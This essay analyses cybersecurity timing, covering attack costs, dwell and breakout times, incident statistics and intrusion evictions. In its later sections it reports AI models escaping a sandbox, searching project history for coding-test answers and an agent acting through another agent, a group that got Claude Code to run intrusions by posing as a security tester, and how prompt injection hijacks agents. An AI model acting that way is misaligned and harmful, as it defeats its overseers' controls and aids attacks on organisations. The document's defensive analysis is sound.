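One objection to Anthropic's view is that an AI attacker has to pay for computing, so patience costs money. The models AISI tested kept getting further as it let them process more text, up to its limit of 100 million tokens. Suppose each attempt costs £150, about what the attack on AISI's platform cost to find, and succeeds 30 per cent of the time. The attacker pays £500 on average for a success. If extra steps halve the chance of success, the average rises to £1,000. The extra £500 would hardly matter to a criminal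 who expects a ransom of £1 million, but one who wants to break into 10,000 small firms would pay £10 million instead of £5 million. Friction can therefore still discourage mass attacks on targets worth little, although it will discourage fewer of them as computing gets cheaper.

A stronger objection is that extra steps give the defender more chances to notice an attack, even if they add almost no delay. If each of ten extra steps carries a 5 per cent chance of setting off an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is 40 per cent. Repeated attempts also give the defender more chances. Suppose each failed attempt in the previous example carries a 20 per cent chance that the defender notices and shuts the attacker out for good. An attacker who succeeds on 30 per cent of attempts will then eventually get in 68 per cent of the time. If extra steps cut the success rate per attempt to 15 per cent,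 that figure falls to 47 per cent. Without detection, the attacker would eventually get in at either success rate by continuing to try.

The experiments support this objection. Scans and failed logins gave away most of the AI attackers, and an attacker grinding through obstacles produces both. An attacker that tries every route is also likely to touch a decoy, though the Tularosa study tested only people. But the defender never noticed the attacker who made more than 80,000 guesses, and AISI's basic alarm system missed everything. Extra steps therefore help only if the alarms work and the response is fast enough to use them. Anthropic's own advice also covers response speed, telling companies to have AI investigate every alarm first and to decide in advance who may take a service offline.

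The Alliance's claim that boundaries buy time to install updates is harder to support from these tests. Without a defender, the military network held out about 44 hours longer than the company network, and not all of that difference was due to its boundaries. Synack's customers took 38 days on average to fix a flaw in 2025. A boundary can protect a flaw for that long if it keeps the attacker from reaching it at all, but then it is working as a hard barrier. A two-day delay is too short for most companies to patch, but it is plenty of time to find and block the attacker, which the Opus defender did in 48 minutes on the military network.

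## What investigated intrusions show

The researchers knew exactly when each attack on the practice networks began, but investigators of an intrusion on a company's own network usually have to work that out afterwards from logs and files the intruder left behind. Several security firms publish averages from such investigations or from surveys of victims. In the latest figures, criminals take half an hour on average to reach a second machine, and the typical intruder goes unnoticed for two weeks.

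### Two weeks unnoticed

Dwell time is the number of days an intruder is present before anyone detects the intrusion. It is the closest measure in real records to D in Schwartau's inequality, although it is counted from the intruder's entry rather than from the start of the attack. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025, gives a median of 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives medians of 10 days for 2023 and 146 for 2015.

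Mandiant attributes most of the latest rise to spies and to North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities. Both want to stay inside the network, and both had a median dwell time of 122 days. Espionage groups made up 16 per cent of the groups Mandiant observed in 2025, twice their share in 2024, while the share of financially motivated groups fell from 55 to 41 per cent.

A shift like this can raise the median even if defenders catch criminals sooner. Suppose defenders take 122 days to find spies and between 0 and 20 days, spread evenly, to find criminals. If a tenth of the intruders are spies, the median for all intruders is about 11 days. The next year, defenders find every criminal within 18 days, but spies make up three-tenths of the intruders. The median rises to about 13 days, although the median for criminals has fallen from 10 to 9.

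A fall in dwell time can be misleading in the same way. Dwell time ends when somebody notices the intruder, which in ransomware cases is often because the attacker has demanded money. Nevada's intruder had been inside for 102 days when the ransomware ran. If the same gang had encrypted the data after ten days, the dwell time would have been a tenth as long, but the state's detection would have been no better. The attackers informed the victim in 44 per cent of the ransomware cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, and the victim noticed first in 41 per cent. Some of the fall in dwell time since 2015 may therefore reflect faster extortion.

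The evidence of improvement is better for who notices intrusions first. Across all of Mandiant's cases, organisations found the first evidence themselves 52 per cent of the time, up from 43 per cent in 2024. Outsiders such as the police told them 34 per cent of the time, down from 43. The attackers revealed the remaining 14 per cent of intrusions in both years, so ransom notes cannot explain the change. It may still partly reflect which organisations hired Mandiant.

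Help Net Security reports that organisations that noticed an intrusion themselves took about nine days to detect it, while those that heard from outsiders took a median of 25. Nine days would have been soon enough in South Carolina, where the attacker began copying the tax database on the thirtieth day. It would be far too late against most of the criminals whose speed CrowdStrike measures.

### Half an hour to the second machine

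Breakout time is the time between an intruder's first access and their move to a second system. For criminal intrusions in 2025, the security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports an average of 29 minutes and a fastest time of 27 seconds. *Mean Time to Breach* (Vakulov, 2026) gives an average of 48 minutes and a fastest time of 51 seconds for the year before. CrowdStrike describes the change in the average as a 65 per cent increase in speed, which means 40 per cent less time.

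Over the longer record, the average breakout time rose before falling to half an hour. CrowdStrike's webcast *Responding to Incidents within the “Breakout Time” Window* gives an early average of one hour and 58 minutes. By 2019 the average had risen to nine hours, although Russian state groups took just under 19 minutes, according to CrowdStrike's *Vendor Hype Gives New Meaning to the Term “Zero Trust Security”*. The average probably depends on which attackers are in the sample as well as on how fast they work.

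The Russian figure also complicates the contrast between fast criminals and patient spies. Breakout time covers only the early step of reaching a second machine, while dwell time covers the whole stay, so a spy can break out in minutes and then remain for months.

Breakout time differs from protection time. Average breakout time leaves out intruders stopped on the first machine, which are the cases where a defence worked best. An intruder may also reach a second machine without causing any loss, and can steal data before reaching one. In one intrusion described in a CrowdStrike (2026) press release, the attacker began sending data out within four minutes of getting in. AlgeriaTech's *The Speed Metric That Should Terrify Every CISO* reports that in the fastest quarter of cases investigated by Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, data theft began after 72 minutes.

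In some intrusions, one criminal group gets in, often with a fake browser update or a malicious advertisement, and passes the access to another group that steals data or runs ransomware. Mandiant found that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group used to sell its access on criminal forums, but now it often installs the second group's malware itself.

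A defender usually has longer than 22 seconds, because the hand-off can happen automatically, before anyone in the second group is at a keyboard. In one case Help Net Security describes, the second group began interactive activity about 70 minutes after the infection, then destroyed the backups and deployed ransomware. Hand-offs also appeared in only 9 per cent of Mandiant's investigations, up from 4 per cent in 2022.

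Mandiant advises security teams to treat routine malware alerts as urgent, since each may be the start of a hand-off. A team with a thousand alarms a day can't read them all quickly enough, so it would have to let software isolate infected machines automatically and accept some interruptions from false alarms.

### Seven days before the patch

Attackers also start using many flaws before a patch exists. Google's analysts found that the average time from a patch's release to exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, meaning a week before the patch. Kutscher (2026), who runs Mandiant's consulting business, concludes in *M-Trends 2026* that exploitation routinely begins before a patch is released.

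The average alone does not show how often that happens. If attackers exploit one flaw 100 days before its patch and nine others three days after theirs, the average is about −7 days, yet prompt patching would still have protected against nine of the ten. In VulnCheck's records, too, most exploited flaws had no known attack before publication. Different attackers may also exploit the same flaw before and after its patch. At least two groups used a SharePoint flaw before Microsoft patched it in July 2025, and three more used it afterwards.

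CrowdStrike has published two incompatible versions of its figure. Its press release states that attackers exploited 42 per cent of vulnerabilities before public disclosure, while its blog reports that the number exploited that early rose by 42 per cent in a year. The share can't be worked out from a growth rate, so until CrowdStrike clarifies which version is correct, neither is much use as a measure of how often patches come too late.

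### One minute, ten minutes, sixty minutes

CrowdStrike based a target for defenders, the 1-10-60 rule, on breakout time. The best organisations should detect an intrusion within one minute, understand it within ten and eject the intruder within an hour, according to CrowdStrike's *Why “Breakout Time” Is Critical to Your Security Strategy*. If these time limits run consecutively, they total 71 minutes, which is 47 minutes less than the early average breakout time of 118 minutes.

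Intruders take an average of 29 minutes to reach a second machine, so a team that exactly meets the 71-minute target will usually find that they have already done so. To keep the original margin in proportion, the team would have to complete all three stages in about 17 minutes. The old target still has some value, because an intruder on two machines may not have stolen anything yet. A team that met it would have finished just before the 72-minute mark in Unit 42's fastest cases, but too late to stop the intruder who began stealing data after four minutes.

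Few organisations came close to meeting the rule even when attackers were slower. In a 2019 survey, CrowdStrike found that organisations took an average of 162 hours to detect, investigate and contain an incident, including 31 hours for containment. Four in five respondents had failed at least once in the past year to stop intruders from reaching the data they wanted, and 44 per cent blamed slow detection.

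Other studies give much longer times. IBM's latest annual study of data breaches covers 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. They took an average of 183 days to identify the breach and 64 more to contain it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). The total rose to 247 days, the first increase after five years of improvement, as the law firm Baker Donelson notes in *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*.

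Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) reports that organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident, down from 81 a year earlier. They contained only 13 per cent of these incidents in under 30 days.

| Measurement | Time | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| First access to second machine, average | 29 minutes | Criminal intrusions in 2025 (CrowdStrike) |
| Detection, investigation and containment, target | 71 minutes | The 1-10-60 rule (CrowdStrike) |
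| Detection, investigation and containment, average | 162 hours | Survey of 2019 (CrowdStrike) |
| Intrusion to detection, median | 14 days | Investigations in 2025 (Mandiant) |
| Identifying a breach, average | 183 days | 602 breached organisations (SecureWorld) |
| Containing a breach after that, average | 64 days | The same organisations (SecureWorld) |
| Containing an insider incident, average | 67 days | 7,490 incidents at 354 organisations (Ponemon Institute) |

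Mandiant's 14 days and IBM's 183 differ partly because one is a median and the other a mean. If nine organisations find an intruder after 14 days and the tenth takes 1,700 days, the median is 14 and the mean is 183. The samples also differ, because IBM's report includes breaches that were not malicious, and organisations may not be looking for a database that an employee left open by mistake.

The containment times describe different things. Sixty minutes is enough to disconnect a machine and disable an account, while 64 days may include finding every copy of the stolen data and repairing the systems involved. The 64-day and 67-day figures are similar, but they aren't independent, because the Ponemon Institute carried out both studies.

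In *Zero risk isn't the job* (2026), Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, cites the 67 days as a warning. He argues that an AI agent that goes wrong resembles an insider and can act far too quickly for a response measured in days. His conclusion is sound, but the figure is a poor benchmark for it. Employee negligence caused 53 per cent of Ponemon's incidents, and few of those involved an opponent trying to outpace the response. Ponemon also counts outsiders' use of stolen credentials as insider incidents.

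In both studies, breaches that took longer to contain also cost more. In IBM's, breaches that lasted less than 200 days cost $4.32 million on average, and longer ones cost $5.65 million. Some of the $1.33 million difference probably reflects the size of the breach, although SecureWorld attributes almost all of it to speed. A breach that reaches every office is both harder to contain and more expensive than one on a single laptop, so a company that shortened its response would save less than the comparison suggests.

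### Stopped before the damage

The most useful statistic for judging whether defences mainly buy time would be the share of intruders that defenders catch before serious harm. Ransomware attacks allow a rough estimate, because encryption is an obvious last step. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 2,158 IT and security managers whose organisations had experienced a ransomware attack in the previous year. The organisations stopped 41 per cent of the attacks before encryption, down from 44 per cent in the 2025 report but up from 21 per cent in 2023. Those with more than 3,000 employees stopped 46 per cent, and those with 250 or fewer stopped 34 per cent.

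In the same survey, attackers encrypted data in 50 per cent of the attacks that the victim's firewall identified before the ransomware ran, 65 per cent of those it identified only afterwards and 71 per cent of those it missed. Even if early detection accounted for the whole difference, identifying every attack before the ransomware ran would have reduced the overall encryption rate only from 56 to 50 per cent.

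Those alarms may have come a few seconds before encryption, or hours before it with nobody on duty. The survey doesn't distinguish the two, though respondents often gave a shortage of security staff as a reason for falling victim. A company would gain more from having someone to answer the alarms if they came hours early, and more from slowing the attacker if they came seconds before encryption. In either case, blocking the stolen password that let the attacker in would have removed the need to stop the attack before encryption began.

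### The missing cases

Investigators mostly see intrusions that went badly. A company that disconnects an infected laptop within five minutes has little reason to hire Mandiant, so the published times leave out many quick successes. Sophos's sample has a similar gap, because a company that blocks a malicious email may never learn that it would have led to ransomware.

Undetected intrusions are missing too, and leaving them out biases the median dwell time the other way, making it too short. If there were one undetected intrusion for every two known ones, the true median would be the time by which defenders had found three-quarters of the known cases. That is longer than 14 days, but nobody knows how many undetected intrusions there are.

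Long intrusions also appear late in the statistics. Mandiant found that intrusions using BRICKSTORM, a backdoor for network devices, lasted 393 days on average. An intrusion that began in December 2025 and lasts that long will not appear in any figures until 2027. A sudden increase in stealthy intrusions could therefore leave the median duration unchanged for a year. By the time such an intrusion is found, the victim may be unable to tell when it began, because many organisations keep logs for only 90 days.

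Almost everyone who publishes these figures sells something that would improve them. Mandiant and CrowdStrike sell investigation and monitoring, and IBM sells security software and services. Sophos announced its survey in *79 percent ransomware attacks originate from compromised identities* (2026), which advises readers to connect their firewalls to detection services of the kind Sophos sells. DTEX, which sponsored Ponemon's insider study, sells tools for managing insider risk. A company that sells detection has more reason to publicise a 27-second breakout than to work out how many intrusions a hardware login key would have prevented.

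These biases affect the figures for any one year more than the changes between years, provided the same firm keeps counting in the same way. They are weakest in comparisons within one data set, such as Sophos's three groups of firewall users. None of the data sets includes how many attempts prevention blocked, so they cannot be used to tell whether prevention or detection brings more of the benefit.

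### How much of this is due to AI

CrowdStrike attributes the shorter breakout time to AI. It reports that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose by 89 per cent in 2025, but that figure counts attacks by groups that use AI, whether or not AI made a particular attack faster. CrowdStrike's announcement does not compare breakout times with and without AI. The average had already fallen from 84 minutes in 2022 to 62 and then 48, so AI is at most part of the explanation.

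Mandiant is more cautious. Kutscher writes that most successful intrusions still came from human and systemic failures, and does not regard AI as the direct cause of the breaches of 2025. Mandiant did see attackers using AI to research targets, write personalised messages and develop malware. QUIETVAULT, a credential-stealing program, checked the victim's computer for an AI command-line tool and used it to search for files worth taking. Mandiant's conclusion carries some weight because its owner, Google, sells AI products for defence and could have profited from a more alarming one.

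IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) seems to contradict Mandiant. The share it reports rose by 56 per cent in a year, so it was about 16 per cent the year before. Most of these breaches involved faked voices or video, or malware made with AI. Both companies can be right about the same breach. If a criminal uses a cloned voice to persuade a help desk to reset a password, IBM can count the breach as AI-enabled and Mandiant can blame the help desk's procedure. A rule that staff must call back on a known number would stop the caller however the breach is classified. IBM's figure also depends on victims recognising AI, which is hard when the only evidence is a well-written email.

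Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes the best-known case of AI doing most of an intrusion. Anthropic concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its programming tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. The operators got the model to do this by presenting the work as defensive testing for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

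At its peak, the model made several requests a second, far more than a human team could. But it also reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent about ten days tracing its extent, closing accounts and warning victims. A patient group can still open another account or switch to a different model after an account is closed.

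Critics doubted how much of this was new. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, questioned in Ars Technica whether attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Others objected that Anthropic had published no network addresses or malware signatures that outside defenders could check. Anthropic sells the model, including for use in defence, so independent confirmation would have helped. Its account is still plausible, particularly since the company admits the model's mistakes. In AISI's tests the following spring, newer models also completed a long attack without human help. But those tests had no active defenders, and Anthropic published no breakout or dwell times for the campaign.

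Mandiant's and CrowdStrike's figures end in December 2025 and IBM's main study ends in February 2026, before Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview in April. They therefore provide little evidence about attackers with models of that strength. In May, IBM surveyed 456 of the same organisations again and found that 85 per cent of respondents planned to increase security spending after learning what the newest models could do. More than half of the organisations already used AI agents to detect and contain threats, but only 18 per cent used them to manage vulnerabilities.

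## Stopping and removing intruders

An alarm reduces the loss only if somebody uses it to remove the intruder. Deleting the infected tool in June did not remove Nevada's intruder, because the backdoor remained. If a company detects 80 per cent of intruders in time and completely removes half of those, it stops 40 per cent of all intruders. Perfect detection would raise that only to 50 per cent, while removing three-quarters of the intruders it already detects would raise it to 60. Detection without removal still lets the company warn customers whose data was stolen, but the intruder can keep stealing.

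The time a defence gains is wasted if the organisation can't remove the intruder. Removal requires logs that show where the intruder has been, someone with the authority to disconnect systems, and a trusted copy of those systems to rebuild from. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) write in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that responders usually finished this work within a day or two when the previous edition appeared in 2012, but now often need weeks or months. They describe what a response should achieve but leave out detailed instructions, which they say change too often and vary too much between organisations.

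### Evicting the SolarWinds intruders

In December 2020 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began responding to an intrusion through Orion, SolarWinds' network-monitoring program. Intruders had added malicious code to several versions of Orion and used it to enter the networks of some of the government agencies and companies running those versions. They then took over the systems that verify users' identities and so reached Microsoft cloud accounts without passing the second login check. On 15 April 2021 the US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

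CISA published its *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* on 14 May 2021, five months after the response began. It applied to federal agencies that had found signs of further activity by the intruders. Those agencies had until 16 July to finish removing the intruders, or 90 days from discovery if they found such signs later.

Any response starts with establishing how far the intruder reached. Nelson and colleagues warn that a team that searches only the machines it already knows about may let the intrusion continue indefinitely on others. CISA told agencies to trace every credential stored on the Orion server to the systems it had opened. If an agency couldn't show that all of this activity was innocent, it had to assume the intruders held the most powerful credentials on the server. Staff had to plan the eviction over separate channels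 because the intruders might be reading their email.

The team also has to preserve evidence before it changes anything, since rebuilding a machine erases traces of the intrusion. Few malware cases reach a court, and Nelson and colleagues do not expect formal evidence handling in every case. But the team still needs copies of logs and disks for its own work, because a file on one machine may show which other machines to search.

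The next step is to contain the intrusion. For an ordinary infection, software can automatically move a laptop to an isolated network. In response to the SolarWinds intrusion, CISA told agencies to disconnect their whole networks from the internet and expected them to stay offline for three to five days. An agency with logs good enough to reliably identify every compromised machine and account could have disconnected only those and avoided most of the disruption.

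With the network offline, agencies had to remove footholds and revoke credentials in a fixed order. Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing users and computers, protects login tickets with a secret key, and an intruder who has stolen the key can forge a ticket for any user. Agencies had to reset this key twice, because after one reset the system still accepts the previous key. They deleted known malware while the resets spread through the network. Next they had to check network devices, rebuild every machine the intruders had altered, and only then change the passwords, because the intruder would capture any new password typed on an infected machine.

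Revoking cloud login tokens came later still. Agencies had to secure administrators' accounts first, because an intruder who controlled one could issue new tokens. Every user then had to log in again, and any program with its own token, which today could be an AI agent, would have needed a new one.

Agencies had to verify each step before reconnecting. Nelson and colleagues also advise checking backups for signs of the intruder before restoring from them. If the team never learns all of a highly skilled intruder's methods, it may have to replace the hardware. CISA also wanted agencies to keep monitoring for weeks after reconnecting, because these intruders had been extremely patient.

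Removing the intruders meant taking a government department offline for most of a week, which an analyst on a night shift cannot authorise. CISA's *SolarWinds and AD M365 Compromise Risk Decisions for Leaders* therefore asked executives to accept the disconnection and provide whatever staff and tools the work required. The intruders may have had administrators' access for months before anyone discovered them, and the deadline for the work fell seven months after the response began. These instructions do not show how many agencies succeeded in removing the intruders.

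### Acting at once or mapping first

CISA had agencies investigate before evicting intruders. An intruder can keep stealing during the investigation, but a team that removes the first backdoor it finds may warn an intruder who has two others. The intruder can then change tools, plant new backdoors and stay quiet until the team stops looking.

Suppose a spy is copying files at a steady rate. If the team acts today, it has a 30 per cent chance of removing every foothold, and if it misses one, the spy stays for another 300 days. On average that means 210 more days of theft. If the team first spends two weeks mapping the intrusion and this raises its chance to 80 per cent, the average falls to 74 days, including the two weeks. Waiting is better whatever the files are worth, as long as each day's theft does the same harm. Waiting would still be better if it raised the chance of complete removal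 by only five percentage points.

The case for waiting is weaker if the team would quickly notice a failed eviction. If it found the remaining foothold after 30 days instead of 300, acting today would mean 21 more days of theft, compared with 20 for waiting. The rate of harm may also change over time. If the spy is about to copy the one database that matters, the team should cut off that database now and deal with the other footholds afterwards.

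Acting quickly is usually better than waiting when the intruder plans to deploy ransomware. Suppose the attacker has an even chance of encrypting the data within the next day. A team that acts now has a 30 per cent chance of removing every foothold, and if it fails, there is an even chance that the attacker encrypts the data immediately. The chance of encryption is then 35 per cent. If the team waits a day, the chance is at least 50 per cent, even if the delay makes removal certain.

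But if an attacker who survives always encrypts the data, acting now carries a 70 per cent risk, and waiting may be better. So the team should first take away what the attacker needs to encrypt everything at once, such as administrator accounts and access to the backup servers. Deleting one piece of malware warns the attacker but leaves that access in place.

Removing an intruder at once makes most sense when they have reached only one or two machines, when the logs go back to the break-in, or when serious damage is close. Mapping the intrusion first is better when the intruder has held administrators' passwords for months and probably has several ways back in, but it requires a team that can watch the intruder without being noticed. Some organisations redirect an attacker to a sandbox, an isolated environment, to study the attacker's methods. Nelson and colleagues advise discussing this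 with the legal department first, and warn that the delay can be dangerous because the attacker may reach other systems.

Defenders can also combine the two approaches. While agencies were still investigating, CISA had them close risky ports, delete firewall rules that nobody could justify, and limit traffic between workstations. Some of these measures are hard barriers and others are friction, and together they restrict an intruder while the team finishes mapping the intrusion. Friction is useful here because the defender already knows about the intruder and is working to remove them. However, an observant intruder may notice the new rules.

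### BRICKSTORM and the missing logs

From March 2025 Mandiant investigated a series of intrusions at American law firms, software providers and other technology companies. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) attributes them to UNC5221 and related groups, all with suspected links to China. The intruders put the BRICKSTORM backdoor on appliances such as firewalls and the servers that manage virtual machines. Companies often leave these appliances out of their inventories, and ordinary monitoring software doesn't run on them. The intruders went unnoticed for 393 days on average.

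An investigator who arrives on day 393 with only the usual 90 days of logs has no logs from the first 303 days. Yoder and colleagues often couldn't determine how the intruders had got in, which leaves the victim unsure whether the entry point is still open.

This is a serious problem for the claim that defences are valuable because they buy time. These victims had more than a year, far longer than any rate limit or extra login step would have given them, and it did not help them. Delay can even make removal harder. If defences slow an unnoticed intruder so that reaching the data takes four months instead of one, the record of the entry has already expired even if the company discovers the theft immediately.

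Removing the malware would not have been enough either. Yoder and colleagues found that the intruders typically worked through one copy of BRICKSTORM and kept two or more other compromised appliances in reserve. They also collected passwords, and in at least two cases they copied whole virtual machines, including the servers that store everyone's login details. Logs from 1 April 2025 show an intruder starting to make such a copy at 3.37 a.m. and deleting it at 4.05. The intruder never switched the copy on, so the security software installed on it never ran.

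At one company, the intruders installed another copy of the BRICKSTORM backdoor after the victim's investigation had begun, and set it to stay silent until a date months ahead. They were evidently watching the response, so delaying the eviction would have preserved little surprise in this case. A team that watched for their return for only a few weeks after the eviction would have seen nothing from this backdoor. In several other cases, BRICKSTORM was already gone from the machine, and investigators found it only in old backups. A company that keeps its backups for a year or more therefore still has some evidence after its logs have expired.

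The security firm Volexity later saw an intruder come back. According to The Hacker News (2026), Volexity found BRICKSTORM on a victim's file-storage system in September 2025 and blamed a group that overlaps with UNC5221. The intruders had installed the backdoor through a flaw that the system's manufacturer did not fix until March 2026. According to Securitricks' *VerdantBamboo* (2026), a summary of Volexity's findings, the intrusion lasted 18 months and also reached the outside company that managed the victim's systems. After the clean-up, the intruders got back in with stolen firewall credentials, set up their own remote access and put a different backdoor on another storage device.

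Changing those credentials during the clean-up would have closed that route, but the victim would also have had to clean the managing company's network at the same time, since an intruder there could probably have stolen the new credentials.

Other appliances may hold intruders that nobody has looked for. *From BRICKSTORM to GRIMBOLT* (Ukhanov, Sislo and colleagues, February 2026) describes a separate group with suspected links to China. The group had been exploiting a flaw in a Dell product for recovering virtual machines since at least mid-2024, more than a year and a half before publication.

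### Salt Typhoon in the telephone networks

In late spring 2024, American agencies began investigating intrusions into telecommunications companies, according to Aerospace Corporation's *FBI, CISA say Chinese hackers are still lurking in US telecom systems*. The intruders, a Chinese group known as Salt Typhoon, took records of whom Americans were calling and when. In a limited number of targeted cases, they also listened to calls or read text messages.

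On 3 December 2024 the agencies published advice on finding and removing the group. Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024) lists basic steps that include keeping activity logs, listing every device on the network and changing default passwords. A company needs the logs and the device list before it can map an intrusion, so a company without them had to do that work while the intruder was still inside. That day a senior official told reporters, "We cannot say with certainty that the adversary has been evicted" (The Record). The agencies were still trying to determine the extent of the breach, and the officials could not predict when the removal would be complete.

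Several large carriers nevertheless claimed to have removed or contained the intruders. Security experts objected in CyberScoop that such statements described a single point in time and didn't account for the many ways intruders could get back in. Both could be right, since a company can honestly report that it has removed every foothold it found even if it missed others.

The FBI later claimed only that the intruders had been contained, not that they had been removed. In FedScoop's *Salt Typhoon ‘largely contained’ in telecom networks*, Brett Leatherman, the head of the FBI's cyber division, described them as "dormant" and unable to move from where they were. If he was right, containment had stopped the theft, but the carriers still had to find the remaining footholds before the intruders became active again.

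Telecommunications networks are especially hard to clean. A carrier can hardly disconnect its customers for the three to five days that CISA prescribed for government departments, so it has to rebuild a few devices at a time while the others keep running. In a 2025 advisory, reported in Briefly's *China's Salt Typhoon gang still present in critical networks*, the United States and its allies warned that Salt Typhoon often alters routers to keep its access and uses trusted connections to enter other networks. The group may therefore return through a partner's network after a carrier has cleaned its own routers. Leatherman said the group had targeted more than 600 organisations in 80 countries.

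T-Mobile seems to have done better. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* reports that in 2024 the company's security chief, Jeff Simon, and three colleagues went to a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the cable to a compromised system. T-Mobile had detected the intrusion early and largely avoided a widespread breach.

Someone with the authority to cut the cable did so immediately, but only after months of searching for suspicious activity, so the team had probably done much of the mapping already. Cutting the cable was also a hard barrier for only that one system, and would have achieved much less at a carrier where the group had altered routers across the country.

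The group has kept appearing elsewhere. According to ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system*, a US Department of Defense investigation found that the group had spent almost a year inside state National Guard networks. In December 2025 a suspected intrusion into the email of congressional committee staff was discovered, though it was unclear whether the group had read any messages.

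In the latest official statement, on 19 February 2026, Michael Machtinger, a senior FBI cyber official, said that Salt Typhoon still posed a broad threat to government and business, as CyberScoop (2026) reported. The group can attack new victims after losing access to old ones, so his warning does not show whether it was still in the carriers' networks. Nearly two years after the investigation began, the public record contained the carriers' own claims and Leatherman's description, "largely contained", but no official confirmation that the intruders were out.

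### Destroyed backups

A ransomware victim with a usable backup can refuse to pay, so attackers now try to destroy the backup first. Kutscher calls this recovery denial. In 2025 Mandiant saw groups, including those using Akira and Qilin ransomware, attack backup systems, identity services and the software that manages virtual machines. Some deleted backups from cloud storage. Others encrypted the storage that holds the virtual machines, which can stop every machine stored there at once without touching the security software inside them.

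Attacks on the identity system can do as much harm as attacks on the data. Some intruders used badly configured certificate settings in Active Directory to create administrator accounts that still work after passwords are changed. Even if a company restores its files and resets every password, the attacker may still have administrator access. If the attacker destroys the directory, staff may be unable to log in to the systems they need for recovery.

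Kutscher recommends separating backups from the company's Active Directory and storing them in a form that nobody can alter or delete. After the separation, a stolen company administrator's password no longer opens the backup system. An attacker could still steal a backup administrator's password, but could not use it to alter or delete the copies. These measures prevent one kind of damage, the loss of backups, however late the company detects the attack.

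Isolated backups don't stop an attacker from stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. Restoring from them also takes time, four weeks in Nevada's case.

A backup may also contain the intruder's backdoor. If the intruder has been inside for more than three months, as in Nevada, and the company keeps backups for only 60 days, every copy dates from after the entry. The company can still take documents and databases from the latest copy, check them, and reinstall the operating systems and programs from the manufacturer. This is slower than restoring whole machines, but it doesn't require a backup from before the intrusion. The company does need a record of how each system was set up, made in advance and stored where the attacker can't reach it.

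### Intruders who come back

Few published figures show how often an evicted intruder returns. The closest measure is Mandiant's count of intrusions that began with an earlier compromise. Kutscher reports that these made up 10 per cent of all intrusions in 2025 and 30 per cent of ransomware cases, up from 15 per cent of ransomware cases in 2024.

These percentages include hand-offs between criminal groups, which can happen before the victim has tried to remove anyone, so they do not measure failed evictions. They also do not show what share of victims suffer a second intrusion. They do support cleaning up minor infections thoroughly, since nearly a third of ransomware cases began with access that somebody already had.

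Incomplete removal could explain the repeated intrusions Holm recorded on the same office computers, but so could other causes. Volexity's evidence is clearer but comes from only one case.

A better measure would be how many evicted intruders come back to the same organisation. A study would have to run for more than a few months to catch backdoors with a timer, like the one Yoder and colleagues found. It would also have to separate returns through an old foothold from new break-ins by the same group, because only the former show that the eviction failed. A new break-in means that prevention failed again, perhaps because the company never closed the original entry point.

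## AI agents inside an organisation's systems

The intruders described so far had to break in or steal a password before they could do harm. An AI agent that a company sets up to answer email or write code starts with an account and permission to use it, so when it does something harmful, there may be no break-in to detect or intruder to remove.

### What valid access changes

An outsider can hijack an agent by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a shared document. If the agent follows them, the attacker can use its account without a password. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts.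 An attacker who takes over one minor tool connected to this agent can change contracts and approve payments. These actions appear in the log as normal work by a trusted agent, which delays detection.

An agent can also overstep without any attacker. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the company's models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task and have searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. Clinton describes a milder case, an agent that helps Anthropic's engineers deal with security incidents. It could read system logs, post in the company's chat and draft documents. The worst outcome its owners could think of was a few sensitive log lines appearing in a restricted channel. In November 2025 they switched it to a newer model and changed nothing else. During an incident, before any engineer had arrived, the agent found the cause and asked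 another agent, which could write code, for a fix.

A person reviewed the fix before it went live, so no harm came of it. But the first agent could evidently act through any other agent it could message, and a list of its own permissions would not have shown that.

In the timing model, Schwartau's assumption that the protection time P is zero is about right for any action an agent already has permission to take. If an agent is allowed to send email, nothing delays a harmful message. At two actions a second, it performs 1,200 actions in the ten minutes an attentive analyst might take to read an alarm and suspend the account.

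P is still infinite for actions the agent has no means of performing. The AI model's resistance to hidden instructions fits the timing model less well, because the AI either ignores an instruction or follows it at full speed, so the resistance adds no delay.

### Why models follow hidden instructions

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection. In December 2025 David C, one of its technical directors, compared it with SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. But a language model receives the user's request and the attacker's email as one stream of text and predicts what comes next.

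Developers can train a model to prioritise the user's instructions, or mark which parts of the text are data. David C thinks these measures make attacks harder but do not remove the weakness. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the "confused deputy", a security term for a privileged program tricked into acting for someone with fewer privileges. Designers should therefore assume that an attacker may gain direct use of every tool the model can call.

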